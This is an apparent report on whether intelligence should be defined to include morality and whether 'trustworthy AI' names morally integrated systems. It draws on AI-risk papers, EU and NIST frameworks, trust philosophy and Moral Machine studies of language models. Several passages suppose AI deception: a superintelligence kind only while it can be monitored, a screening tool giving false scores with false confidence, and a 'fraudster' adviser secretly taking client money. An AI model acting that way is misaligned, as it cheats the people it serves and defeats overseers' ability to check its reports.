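*Moral Intelligence* (2005), a book about business leadership by Doug Lennick and Fred Kiel, lists four competencies: integrity, responsibility, forgiveness and compassion. It presents moral intelligence as a skill that people can improve with practice. That seems partly right, since comforting a grieving colleague takes skill. But the book also counts telling the truth as part of integrity, and most people who lie already have the skill to tell the truth.

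Their proposal also doesn't exclude immoral intelligence. If moral intelligence is a separate kind, someone can have very little of it and a lot of the ordinary kind, just as someone can be tone-deaf and good at chess.

Robert Sternberg's *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) is a more serious challenge, because he wants to change what "intelligence" means. He observes that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points in the twentieth century, while people with high IQs did little to stop climate change and other dangers, and sometimes caused them. Psychologists have long described intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment, and a species that ruins its environment is adapting badly. Sternberg concludes that people should use their intelligence for a common good, and that tests that ignore this measure the wrong thing.

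The argument wrongly switches from individuals to the species. An oil executive who hides research on global warming may be adapting very well to his own environment, where he answers to shareholders and can look forward to a comfortable retirement. Humanity as a whole does badly, but a group can do badly even if every member reasons well about his own interests. Fishermen who each take a few too many cod, for example, can empty a sea without any of them making a mistake in reasoning. Sternberg could answer that a test of individual cleverness therefore leaves out something important. It does, but an eye test also leaves out important things, and their importance doesn't make them part of eyesight.

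In earlier work, Sternberg called the use of one's abilities for a common good "wisdom". *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue* (Baltes, 2004) also uses that word for the combination of mind and virtue. So psychologists already had a pair of terms like Aristotle's before anyone proposed to merge them.

### Superintelligence and benevolence

Two AI papers with apparently opposite titles show how much can depend on word choice. One of them, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010), considers three ways greater intelligence might make a machine treat people well without anybody designing it to.

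The machine might be kind because kindness serves its goals, as a shopkeeper is polite to customers who could go elsewhere. It might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman thought none of these was likely enough to rely on.

*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises Fox's case against the first. Being kind benefits you when other people can monitor, punish and reward you, and we may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. A LessWrong wiki article on benevolence, which Fox's *AI Risk* lists among his writings, deals with the third. People sometimes start being kind for advantage and come to care about kindness itself, but a powerful machine would probably avoid such a change, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser keeps its goal.

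Mark Waser replied in *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence* (2011). He agreed that, under Fox and Shulman's definition of intelligence, an agent's goal comes from outside it, so an evil goal would prevent even a superintelligence from being benevolent. He therefore based his argument on wisdom, which he defined as choosing the goal of fulfilling as many goals as possible. He argued that an agent with this goal becomes more benevolent as it becomes more intelligent.

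The two titles are therefore compatible. Fox and Shulman deny that ability brings good aims, and Waser says that ability plus a particular good aim brings good behaviour. Waser's claim is nearly true by definition, but fulfilling as many goals as possible may not always be good. If ten men want to rob an eleventh, robbing him fulfils ten goals and frustrates one. Waser could reply that people who live in fear of robbers achieve fewer of their goals in the long run, which is probably true in most cases.

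Waser also claims that agents will tend to become benevolent unless something counteracts that tendency, and this is the real disagreement with Fox and Shulman. It is a version of the production claim, and the paper's definition of wisdom doesn't make it any more plausible.

Other researchers have since taken up "artificial wisdom" as a name for what they want machines to have. Dilip Jeste and colleagues, who wrote about it in 2020, include empathy, compassion and reflection on oneself. The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai considered an argument, which he went on to answer, that no machine could have it:

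1. A wise agent can deliberate about the final goal of what it is doing.
2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about that goal.
3. An artificially wise system would at bottom be an intelligent agent.
4. So it could not be wise.

The second step is the weak one. Intelligence in the goal-achievement sense doesn't prevent a machine from deliberating about its final goals, even though it doesn't include that ability. Similarly, some good swimmers speak French, though being a good swimmer doesn't involve knowing French. A machine could in principle have both abilities, and "wise" would be a reasonable word for one that used both well.

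### Ethical judgement as part of general intelligence

Some recent writers want to require ethical judgement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They don't all mean the same thing by this requirement.

*Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a long survey of the field by Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), states that "True AGI must operate within a comprehensive ethical and moral framework." This is probably a safety requirement rather than part of the definition, so a system without such a framework could be dangerous and still count as AGI. The survey opens by defining intelligence as the capacity to acquire, apply and adapt knowledge across tasks and environments, and AGI as broad, human-level reasoning and learning without retraining for each task. Neither definition mentions morality. Ethics comes up later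 as a recommendation that developers embed ethical principles from the start and keep people involved to hold the system accountable.

Geudens (2026) makes a clearer proposal in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*. He thinks a system should count as generally intelligent only if it can re-examine both its picture of the world (epistemic generality) and the goals and values it has been given (normative generality). Without normative generality, he says, we risk building "alarmingly capable idiots". A system that had it could recognise that a goal was incoherent, destructive, based on a false premise or not worth pursuing.

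The ability to re-examine goals does not amount to morality, though Geudens is right that it is odd to let a machine revise its plan but never the plan's purpose. A young doctor may re-examine her wish to help the poor and decide that she would rather be rich. An immoral system can therefore have normative generality if the term only means being able to reconsider goals. If it means reaching the right conclusions, examiners need to know what those are. For example, a machine ordered to stock a hospital pharmacy and then to poison a reservoir shows no more judgement by objecting to both orders than by objecting to neither. To mark this test, the examiners must already have decided which order was bad.

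In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari (2026) makes the boldest claim, that the paperclip maximiser is a logical contradiction. He says he is completing the goal-achievement definition, not replacing it, by asking what a machine would need to achieve goals on the scale of the whole world. He argues that it would need an accurate model of the world, including itself and everything it depends on. A machine with such a model would work out that wrecking those things would defeat its own goals. Morari calls this concern for the surrounding systems "ethical cognition".

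Morari describes something closer to prudence than to ethics. A dairy farmer depends on his cows and keeps them healthy, but he sends them to slaughter when they stop giving milk. A machine would likewise have a reason to look after people only for as long as it needed them. Morari answers that the dependence is permanent, because no machine could absorb its whole environment. No shortcut can predict processes such as weather and evolution, so something would always be outside the machine's control. But a sailor depends on weather that he can't predict, and he doesn't treat the weather ethically. A machine could also depend permanently on other parts of its environment without depending permanently on people.

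Morari also argues that any very large goal breaks up into smaller ones that conflict. For example, in a company that wants to maximise profit, one department tries to cut costs while another tries to improve quality. He thinks whatever settles such conflicts is functionally equivalent to ethics. By that standard, even a drug cartel has ethics, because someone has to decide how to divide its spending between boats and bribes.

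Morari regards knowing what is right but not doing it as a lack of intelligence. He compares it to a smoker whose knowledge that smoking kills never reaches the part of him that lights the cigarette. This account fits the smoker because he wants to live, so smoking defeats his own aims. But Hume's sensible knave has no such gap between knowledge and action, because cheating serves his aims, so he can be highly intelligent by Morari's definition.

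### A word that praises

A more general argument for including morality starts from the claim in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Bravery is a standard example. When we call someone brave, we mean that they faced danger, and we also praise them for it. Similarly, when we call behaviour intelligent, we describe it and also say that it is in some way desirable. This would explain why "immoral intelligence" sounds wrong to some people, since we would be condemning and praising the same thing.

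The praise need not be moral, though. Calling a murderer's alibi good, for example, is not moral praise. Gardner's definition of an intelligence is openly evaluative, since it requires an ability to solve problems or make things that a culture values, but he left morality out.

Defenders of including morality have a stronger reply, which is that an alibi is a single piece of work, but calling a person intelligent praises their thinking in general, and some thinking is about what to aim at. People do call aims stupid. If a man spends his life savings suing a neighbour over a hedge, his friends may call him a fool even if he hires an excellent lawyer and wins.

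This point about English usage is valid, but it doesn't extend to morality. His friends call him a fool mainly because they think he is ruining his own life. Few people would call a woman stupid for successfully poisoning her uncle to get his money. They would use a stronger word that doesn't describe her intellect.

If the praise includes moral praise, however, someone has to decide whose morality counts. Geudens himself observes that people still disagree about rights, duties and justice, and he objects to companies and governments making such choices for machines. Bruiger (2021) notes in *The Value Alignment Problem* that even ordinary intelligence tests depend on what the testers value. Including morality would give testers much more to disagree about.

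Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, shows how far the disagreement could go. He imagines a superintelligence with a godlike ability to take others' perspectives. He doubts that it would be especially friendly to humans, and says it is unclear how a benevolent one could want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to live on Earth in our present form. Someone who shares his horror at how we treat animals might design a moral test that nearly all readers of this report would fail.

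The best reply is that disagreement about hard cases doesn't stop us from judging clear ones. Doctors disagree about whether mild sadness is an illness, but they agree that a broken leg is bad for you, and nobody proposes giving up the concept of health. Likewise, people who disagree about euthanasia or eating meat can agree that it is wrong to swindle pensioners. An inclusive definition could require only that an agent avoid wrongs practically everyone recognises.

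That reply answers the claim that nobody could apply such a definition. It also makes the definition much less ambitious, because clear cases give us a minimum standard rather than a scale. Among systems that met the minimum, the one with more ability would still be the more intelligent.

Which moral errors seem clear also changes over time. Aristotle, whose account of practical wisdom is the model for definitions that include morality, defended slavery as natural and just, which is now among the clearest moral errors. Most people would find it more natural to say that one of the most intelligent men who ever lived was badly wrong about slavery than to say that he was not fully intelligent. A defender of the inclusive definition can reply that he was not, and this reply has some merit, since his arguments for slavery were among his worst.

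### Values that definitions already contain

Another defence starts from the claim that current definitions aren't neutral. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this definition gives less importance to unpaid work. A machine that could do the accounts of every bank in London but couldn't comfort a child might therefore qualify. They also discuss Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who suggested testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted to see whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee.

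Even people who try to keep values out of their definitions end up making choices based on them. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* (2023) aims to provide a common language for comparing systems, but it leaves out physical tasks and argues that tests should reflect things people value besides money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that every definition of AGI reflects political, social and ethical priorities. If so, the argument goes, a definition that includes morality can't be faulted just for reflecting moral values.

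This is correct, and it refutes the objection that including morality would bring values into a subject that was free of them. But the values that lead us to measure something are different from the thing we measure. Doctors take people's temperatures because they care about their health, and a thermometer still measures only temperature. Similarly, someone may have moral reasons for testing whether machines can look after the elderly, but the test would measure how well the machines do it. A machine that did it brilliantly in order to take the patients' savings might get full marks.

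Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make the values behind definitions explicit and to let more people help choose them. They don't claim that an intelligent agent must be a good one. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) accept that intelligence is a thick concept and admit that their own label, "True Intelligence", is praise, but they maintain that the conditions behind the label are matters of fact. For example, whether a system can revise what it knows without retraining doesn't depend on whether anybody approves of it.

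A measure of intelligence that includes morality combines two quantities. Suppose a test gives each agent up to 100 points for ability and up to 100 for morality, then averages them. A skilled swindler with 90 for ability and 10 for morality gets 50, and so does a kind but incompetent assistant with 10 for ability and 90 for morality. Multiplying the two numbers instead gives both agents 900. Anyone who sees only the final score can't tell which kind of agent to expect, and the two would require quite different precautions.

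Aristotle's model suggests a third method, which is to make morality a condition of getting any score. The swindler then scores zero, the same as an inanimate object. For anyone who worries about dangerous machines, this is the worst result of the three, because it hides the ability of the agents we most need to assess.

A defender can reply that other measures also combine different things. A driving test covers eyesight, control of the car and knowledge of the law, and an IQ test covers vocabulary and puzzles. But people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at puzzles, so you can infer a fair amount about each from the total. The studies of psychopathy found only weak relations between intelligence and traits such as coldness, which suggests that you could infer much less from a score that combined intelligence with morality. The driving test is a better comparison, since its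 purpose is to decide who may drive, and for that we want every condition met. It supports using a combined test to decide which machines to deploy. But because a driving licence isn't a measure of eyesight, the comparison doesn't support calling the combined result intelligence.

Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 combined intelligence and morality in one legal category. It recognised a class of "moral imbeciles", people with a lasting mental defect and strong criminal tendencies that punishment did little to deter, and let the authorities confine them in institutions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that critics have called the history of intelligence testing racist and ableist, which is another reason to be careful about including morality in the definition. A low score already does harm when it suggests only that someone is bad at puzzles, and it could do more if it also suggested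 that they were a bad person.

### What the word encourages people to build

The most practical argument for including morality is that researchers build what they define as intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that leaving physical tasks out of a definition affects which systems developers are likely to build. Subasioglu and Subasioglu complain that definitions based on performance suit investors. They cite reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profits. Systems that made this much through fraud would meet that definition.

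If intelligence included morality, a company that had built a powerful but amoral machine could claim only to be halfway to the field's great goal. Separate names for ability and morality might instead encourage people to treat ability as the main project and morality as something to add later. Some people who work on AI alignment already plan to make machines reliably do what we want first, and decide later which values they should have.

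Definitions probably have some influence of this kind, but it is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI may have chosen its definition because it already wanted to build machines that do valuable work. If so, a different definition would have changed the wording of its charter more than the machines it built. Most customers of AI companies would also still pay for ability.

Defining intelligence to include morality might even make things worse. Under this definition, a machine that can design a deadly virus and has no scruples about doing so isn't fully intelligent, but it can still design the virus. If a law required special precautions for superintelligent machines, the manufacturer's lawyers could argue that the law didn't cover this machine because it has no scruples.

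Defenders of the inclusive definition can answer that legislators could regulate "capability" instead, a term researchers already use when they test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. This is compatible with the inclusive definition and answers the legal objection. But defenders then also need two words, one for ability and one for ability joined to morality. They would still disagree with the separate-names proposal only about which of the two should have the more flattering name, "intelligence".

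That choice still matters because people won't all learn the new meaning at once. Developers have called their machines intelligent for seventy years based on what the machines can do, and they are unlikely to stop. If the public came to believe that intelligent machines are moral by definition, people would take every such announcement as an assurance that the machine is moral, even though nobody had checked.

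## Trustworthy AI as the name for morally integrated systems

Under the separate-names proposal, a system is "trustworthy AI" when moral considerations govern both its goals and its means. Anyone may choose the word for a new technical term, but "trustworthy" already has an official meaning, an engineering meaning and a long history in moral philosophy, none of which quite matches the proposal.

### The official meaning

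In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for AI. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and the experts list seven requirements that a system should meet. A program that reads handwritten postcodes for a post office shows what they involve:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and step in. Postal workers can correct a code that the program misreads.
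- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and secure, and has a fallback plan. Envelopes that the program can't read go to a person.
- Privacy and data governance: the post office deletes its pictures of the envelopes.
- Transparency: people can trace and explain the system's decisions. The post office keeps a log of what the program read.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the program reads the handwriting of people who cross their sevens as well as anyone else's.
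- Societal and environmental well-being: the program uses little electricity.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whose letters go astray can complain and get compensation.

A post office could meet all seven requirements with a program that has no values or desires, not even a desire for letters to arrive. So a system can be trustworthy in the official sense without being morally integrated.

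Much of the list also describes the organization behind an AI program rather than the program itself. For example, the experts want business models to be transparent, but a program has no business model. In 2020 they turned the guidelines into a checklist that developers and users of AI fill in for themselves. In AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a group of academics asks whether "trustworthy" is supposed to describe the AI, the people behind it, or both, and what the word adds to "reliable" or "ethical".

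The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar list. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes a trustworthy system as one that does its intended job (validity) and keeps doing it without failing (reliability). The system also doesn't endanger anyone, withstands attacks, and recovers from mishaps. Somebody answers for its results, people can find out how it works and what its outputs mean, and it protects privacy and treats people fairly. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the rest, and calls the whole list "inextricably tied to social and organizational behavior". It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, protecting people's privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce. The owners of the postcode reader would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, because the reader can't make that decision.

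Neither text is a law. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework that contains NIST's list as voluntary and non-binding. The framework may change, since NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says a revision is under way. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note on applying it to critical infrastructure. Europe now also has a law, the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets different duties for each. TAILOR's *Trustworthy AI*, from a research project on the subject, names the Act and the 2019 guidelines as the two fundamental sources.

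The Commission's definition contains the word "ethical", as a defender of the separate-names proposal might point out, and the people who wrote the requirements plainly cared about rights and fairness. But a system can meet those requirements without being moved by moral considerations itself, just as a curtain protects privacy without caring about it.

Some engineers use "trustworthy" without any moral meaning. The Industrial Internet Consortium's *Managing and Assessing Trustworthiness for IIoT in Practice* (2019) defines trustworthiness as the degree of confidence one has that a system will perform as expected despite disturbances, human errors, faults and attacks. A landmine that always explodes when someone steps on it could meet this definition.

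### Relying on something and trusting someone

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes relying on someone from trusting them. Immanuel Kant is said to have kept such regular habits that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. Trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible.

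Baier described trust as letting someone else look after something you care about. Trust therefore concerns a particular person and a particular thing. Parents may, for example, trust a neighbour with their children but not with their car. The neighbour must also be both willing and competent, so loving the children is not enough if the neighbour forgets to feed them.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, report that most philosophers now think of trustworthiness as reliability plus something else, but disagree about what. Baier says it is goodwill, while others have suggested a disposition to cooperate or an emotional sensitivity to moral values. Dorsch and Deroy themselves say that we expect people we trust to do the right thing for the right reasons. If you know that your cousin is reliable but immoral, her reliability may be a reason not to trust her, because you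 can rely on her to behave badly.

But someone can have goodwill towards the person who trusts them without being moral. A gangster's accountant may be loyal to him and keep his books well, which gives the gangster good reason to trust him but gives the tax office none. Baier observed that conspiracies depend on trust as much as decent relationships do. An AI assistant with goodwill only towards its owner would resemble the accountant. A morally integrated assistant might refuse to do the gangster's books, so he would have good reason not to trust it with them. "Trustworthy" therefore fits the proposal only if it means something like deserving the trust of everyone the system affects, at least in matters where they are not asking for help with doing wrong.

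### Whether a machine can deserve trust

The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He added that calling AI trustworthy makes it seem human and diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the Commission's expert group, calls the guidelines a compromise he isn't proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

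This is too strong as a claim about English, since it makes sense to call a rope or a map trustworthy. But calling a rope trustworthy only means that it won't break. The separate-names proposal needs a word for systems that act well because of moral considerations, so the example doesn't help it.

A better reply is that Ryan's reasons concern current machines. Dorsch and Deroy agree with him that today's AI can't be morally trustworthy, but they leave open what later systems might be like. They rely on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between obeying a rule and following a norm, which one has to feel or understand. A child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong is following a norm, while Jupiter staying in its orbit is not. Dorsch and Deroy think AI is more like Jupiter, because it updates its models according to operational rules.

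If they are right, no existing machine is morally integrated either, so the proposal's label doesn't apply to anything yet. That doesn't refute the proposal, because it can be useful to name something people hope to build. But it means anyone who sells "trustworthy AI" today must be using the term in another sense.

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, wants machines that pursue goals rationally and in line with technical, legal and ethical standards, which is close to moral integration. But he thinks that tests of behaviour can't establish whether a machine does this. If a machine asserts that the Earth is flat, we can't tell whether it is lying or mistaken unless we know what it knows. He also expects that an AI system could pass final medical exams as well as students do, but says it still shouldn't practise medicine because it would lack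 the empathy, judgement and accountability that people take for granted in a doctor.

If Sifakis's argument showed that behaviour is no evidence of values, it would also count against trusting people, since we can't look inside a doctor's head either, and Madoff's clients took his conscience for granted. But the same good behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine, because we know from our own case roughly how conscience works in human beings and have less to go on with machines. Sifakis also notes that a person who breaks the rules may face punishment, whereas it makes no sense to put a machine in jail.

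### Whether reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy go further than Ryan. They argue that even if engineers could build morally trustworthy AI, we wouldn't need it.

Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that scores calls alleging child mistreatment. The score predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the family in the long term. If it is high enough, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a staff member, called the screener, decides whether to open one, taking the score into account.

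The screener needs to know when to follow the score and when to ignore it. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the program with a perfectly moral person. The screener would still have to work out whether this person's prediction was correct, because someone can be good without knowing which facts predict abuse. It also wouldn't help much if the program had emotions and reported that a score of 15 out of 20 came from fear rather than sadness. An amoral system that was good at finding the relevant facts would be more useful.

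What would help, they say, is a second number that indicates how reliable the first one is. A score of 18 out of 20 means one thing if the program is 80 percent confident in it and quite another if it is 20 percent confident. They cite a 2020 experiment in which people who saw such numbers were better at judging when to rely on an AI system. (One measure they suggest, the F1 score, summarises how well a program has done over many cases. It would be the same for every family, so it couldn't pick out the doubtful ones. The screener would need an estimate for the case at hand, which some programs also provide.)

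Dorsch and Deroy also want people to stop saying "trustworthy" where "reliable" would do. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly out of spite, which tends to raise the tool's score. If the tool learned to discount these reports, Dorsch and Deroy would say only that it had become more accurate, though others might call it morally accountable.

This argument is convincing for the screening tool, but they restrict it to programs trained on data with known right answers, and it is much weaker for a system with aims of its own. As they remark, someone can be a perfectly competent liar. A machine that wanted a certain family investigated could give a false score and claim to be very sure of it, and the claimed confidence would mislead the screener further. So a machine's ability to estimate its own reliability well gives little reason to trust it unless it also reports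 the estimate honestly.

Dorsch and Deroy accept that moral trust is useful when someone has no track record. Suppose you ask your partner, who has never cut anyone's hair, to cut yours. Your partner isn't reliable at cutting hair, but will be careful because they care how you would feel if they weren't. Dorsch and Deroy argue that this is irrelevant to machines, because nobody should use a machine for a task it hasn't been trained to do. That is sensible advice for a screening tool, but it is hard to follow with a general-purpose assistant, which people buy partly for tasks that nobody has tested it on. Good intentions might matter in such a system for the same reason they matter in your partner.

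### Trusting the people behind the machine

One can also answer Ryan and Metzinger by agreeing that it is people we trust, and adding that we trust them *through* the machine. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) defend a view of this kind in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that people become persons through their relationships with others.

Amugongo and colleagues think of trust in AI as trust in the relationships between users, developers, lawmakers and everyone else involved. They object to treating it as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. An explanation of a medical program's advice may satisfy the regulator and mean nothing to the patient. People who have suffered discrimination or surveillance may reasonably distrust a system that passes every test. If a chatbot's design deceives people by encouraging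 them to become emotionally attached to it, the designers have failed to treat them with honesty and respect. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to build trust by working with communities over a long time, following the principles of communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and openness about design.

This view explains why the official definitions cover organisations as well as systems, and why a certificate may do little to win people over. But Amugongo and colleagues say that trustworthiness is a relation that people experience, which seems to confuse being trusted with deserving trust. An honest plumber who moves to a town where other plumbers have cheated everyone is trustworthy from the day he arrives, even if he finds no customers for years.

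Their account is also of limited use to the separate-names proposal, because it places morality outside the machine. The people behind a machine may be honest even if the machine has no morals. That may be the best arrangement for most machines, but a morally integrated system is supposed to have moral considerations of its own.

### Four financial advisers

Suppose that four AI systems help people with their retirement savings:

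- The fraudster picks investments better than most professionals do, and secretly moves a little of each client's money into an account that it controls.
- The bungler wants its clients to have a comfortable old age, but it misunderstands risk and puts a 70-year-old's savings into a single mining company.
- The calculator works out correctly how large a pension a given sum will buy. It does nothing else and has no values.
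- The good adviser is as able as the fraudster but wants its clients to do well, and it won't cheat them or anyone else.

| System | Trustworthy in the official sense | Trustworthy in Baier's sense | Morally integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | No | No | No |
| Bungler | No | Not with savings | Yes, if its mistakes are honest |
| Calculator | Yes, if the company behind it does its part | No, people can only rely on it | No |
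| Good adviser | Only if the company behind it does its part | Yes, if a machine can have goodwill | Yes |

The fraudster breaks the law, so it isn't trustworthy in the official sense, but it might look trustworthy for years. It could keep its clients' data private, explain its investments clearly and earn excellent returns. A company that didn't know about the secret account might fill in the Commission's checklist in good faith. The clients would mistakenly trust the fraudster, just as Madoff's clients trusted him.

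The bungler isn't trustworthy in the official sense because it isn't reliable. NIST describes inaccurate systems as undesirable even if they are secure, transparent and respectful of privacy. In Baier's sense, clients could perhaps trust the bungler to keep a secret, but not with their savings. The bungler can still be morally integrated, because the definition concerns what governs a system's goals and means and doesn't require success. But a conscientious adviser that knew it was bad with money would send its clients elsewhere, and one that never checked would be negligent. So the bungler counts as morally integrated only if it has taken reasonable care and is still mistaken about its own ability.

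The good adviser doesn't automatically qualify as trustworthy in the official sense. If nobody can audit its decisions, or if clients have no way to complain, it fails on accountability however good it is. An able and honest surgeon without a licence is in a similar position. Her patients don't object to her character, but they can't check it, so the hospital is right to require a licence.

So neither the official sense of "trustworthy" nor Baier's applies to the same systems as "morally integrated". The official sense includes the calculator, which has no values, and can exclude the good adviser. Baier's sense correctly excludes the calculator, but it also excludes the bungler when savings are at stake. Defenders of the separate-names proposal could fix this by calling a system trustworthy only if it is both morally integrated and good at its job.

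That would be a sensible use of the word. But a trustworthy machine would then have to be capable as well as moral, so morality, rather than trustworthiness, is the part of a good machine that intelligence leaves out. A company that had built a very capable machine couldn't make it trustworthy without also asking whether it was capable at the particular task people wanted to trust it with.

The competence that trust requires also differs from general intelligence. A bookkeeper of modest intelligence may be trustworthy with a shop's accounts if she is honest, good at bookkeeping and knows when to ask for help. A brilliant physicist who has never seen a ledger would be a worse choice. More intelligence would probably make a well-meaning but incompetent system more trustworthy, but it would only make a deceptive system harder to catch.

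### Beneficial, aligned, ethical or wise

Russell calls the machines he wants "beneficial", meaning that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. The word also appears in the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of aims for AI research. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, quote the principle that research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". They also report that roughly half of the published frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefit.

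For London and Heidari, a system provides meaningful benefit if it helps people pursue the plans that matter to them and respects their basic rights. Helping someone achieve an objective isn't enough, because the objective may be trivial, or the system may wrong the person by deceiving or exploiting them. This standard rules out the fraudster, even if its clients end up richer than they would have been. It doesn't rule out the calculator, because "beneficial" describes what a thing does for people, not its motives, and so applies even to penicillin.

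"Aligned" usually means that a system's behaviour fits somebody's values or intentions, but it doesn't specify whose. If the fraudster's owner had told it to steal, it would be aligned with its owner. Researchers who mean alignment with human values in general can say so, but people disagree about those values, and a system might conform to them only out of obedience. A guard who treats prisoners decently only because he was ordered to is not morally integrated, and he would stop if his orders changed.

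The word "ethical" is ambiguous. It can mean only that something was produced and traded fairly, as with ethical coffee, and in that sense the calculator could be ethical AI. It can also describe AI that makes ethical judgements, which critics say machines can't do. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, objects to the assumption that engineers can simply choose moral values and translate them into computations. She thinks that taking AI ethics seriously would require artificial general intelligence, and that without it "value alignment" is only "cargo cult ethics", an imitation of the outward form. But general intelligence wouldn't be enough, since the fraudster could have it and still steal.

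Sifakis complains that technology companies use "responsible", "aligned" and "ethical" in their marketing as if these were established features of their products. He adds that many supposed ethical failures of AI are safety failures. When a Tesla driver died because the car's Autopilot didn't recognise an oncoming truck, the car had not chosen to break a moral rule. But the people who decide how to test and advertise such a system do make moral choices, and calling the crash a technical failure shouldn't excuse them.

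"Wise" best distinguishes the four advisers, since it requires both good aims and the competence to pursue them. It excludes the fraudster, the bungler and the calculator, leaving only the good adviser. Its drawback is that few people meet the standard of practical wisdom. An adviser could be honest, kind and excellent with pensions, and give its clients no reason to complain, without being wise about anything else.

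"Trustworthy" sets a more suitable standard, because a system can be trustworthy with some things and not others. Officials also know the word. But because the word is already in use, the maker of the postcode reader could truthfully advertise it as trustworthy AI, and buyers who had learned the proposal's definition would think it had a conscience. "Morally integrated" is an ugly phrase, but it is less likely to cause that mistake.

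## Evidence on whether ability and moral conduct come apart in AI

The separate-names proposal assumes that ability and morality are different things in machines. If they always rose and fell together, one name would be enough in practice. Researchers can test whether they do by comparing models of different ability, or by changing one model's conduct and seeing whether its ability changes too. We learn more from the second method, because models of different ability usually differ in many other ways.

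### Larger models and human moral judgements

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar dilemmas to 52 models. They estimated how much each of nine factors, such as age, sex and the number of people at risk, changed the probability that a model would spare a group. When people decide, for example, the probability of sparing a group is about 0.5 higher if it is young rather than old. They then combined the nine differences between a model and the human average into one distance, with zero meaning a perfect match.

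Among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people (the correlation between size and distance was −0.54). Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while those with 1 to 3 billion had distances of 1.2 to 1.5. Newer models were not reliably closer. The distance for Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0 over successive versions. A January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6, but most of the later GPT-4o and o1 models, which were generally more capable, had distances of 0.9 to 1.0.

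Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 75 model configurations and found that the distance is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 percent closer to people's judgments, and a model must be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones.

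Myers and Everett attribute findings like these to the safety training developers give capable models. Takemoto's data offer a partial test. If better training explained the link, newer models should match people better than older ones of the same size, and they didn't. But 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for training to improve. Companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training in any year. Takemoto also preferred versions trained to follow instructions, because raw models often answer such questions unreliably, so the results can't show the effect of size alone. He acknowledges that only controlled experiments could do that, and that these are impractical for models this large.

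Developers probably haven't trained their models specifically on dilemmas about swerving cars, which counts in Takemoto's favour. But safety training on other subjects could still affect the answers, and the fine-tuning experiments described below show that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour well beyond it.

A closer match to the average person isn't always a moral improvement, either. People in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to spare fit people over overweight people, and people of high social status, such as executives, over people of low status, such as the homeless. The strengths of these two preferences were about 0.2 and 0.3. A model that gave no weight to fitness or status but agreed with people on everything else would have a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36, so it would score worse than a model that shared both preferences.

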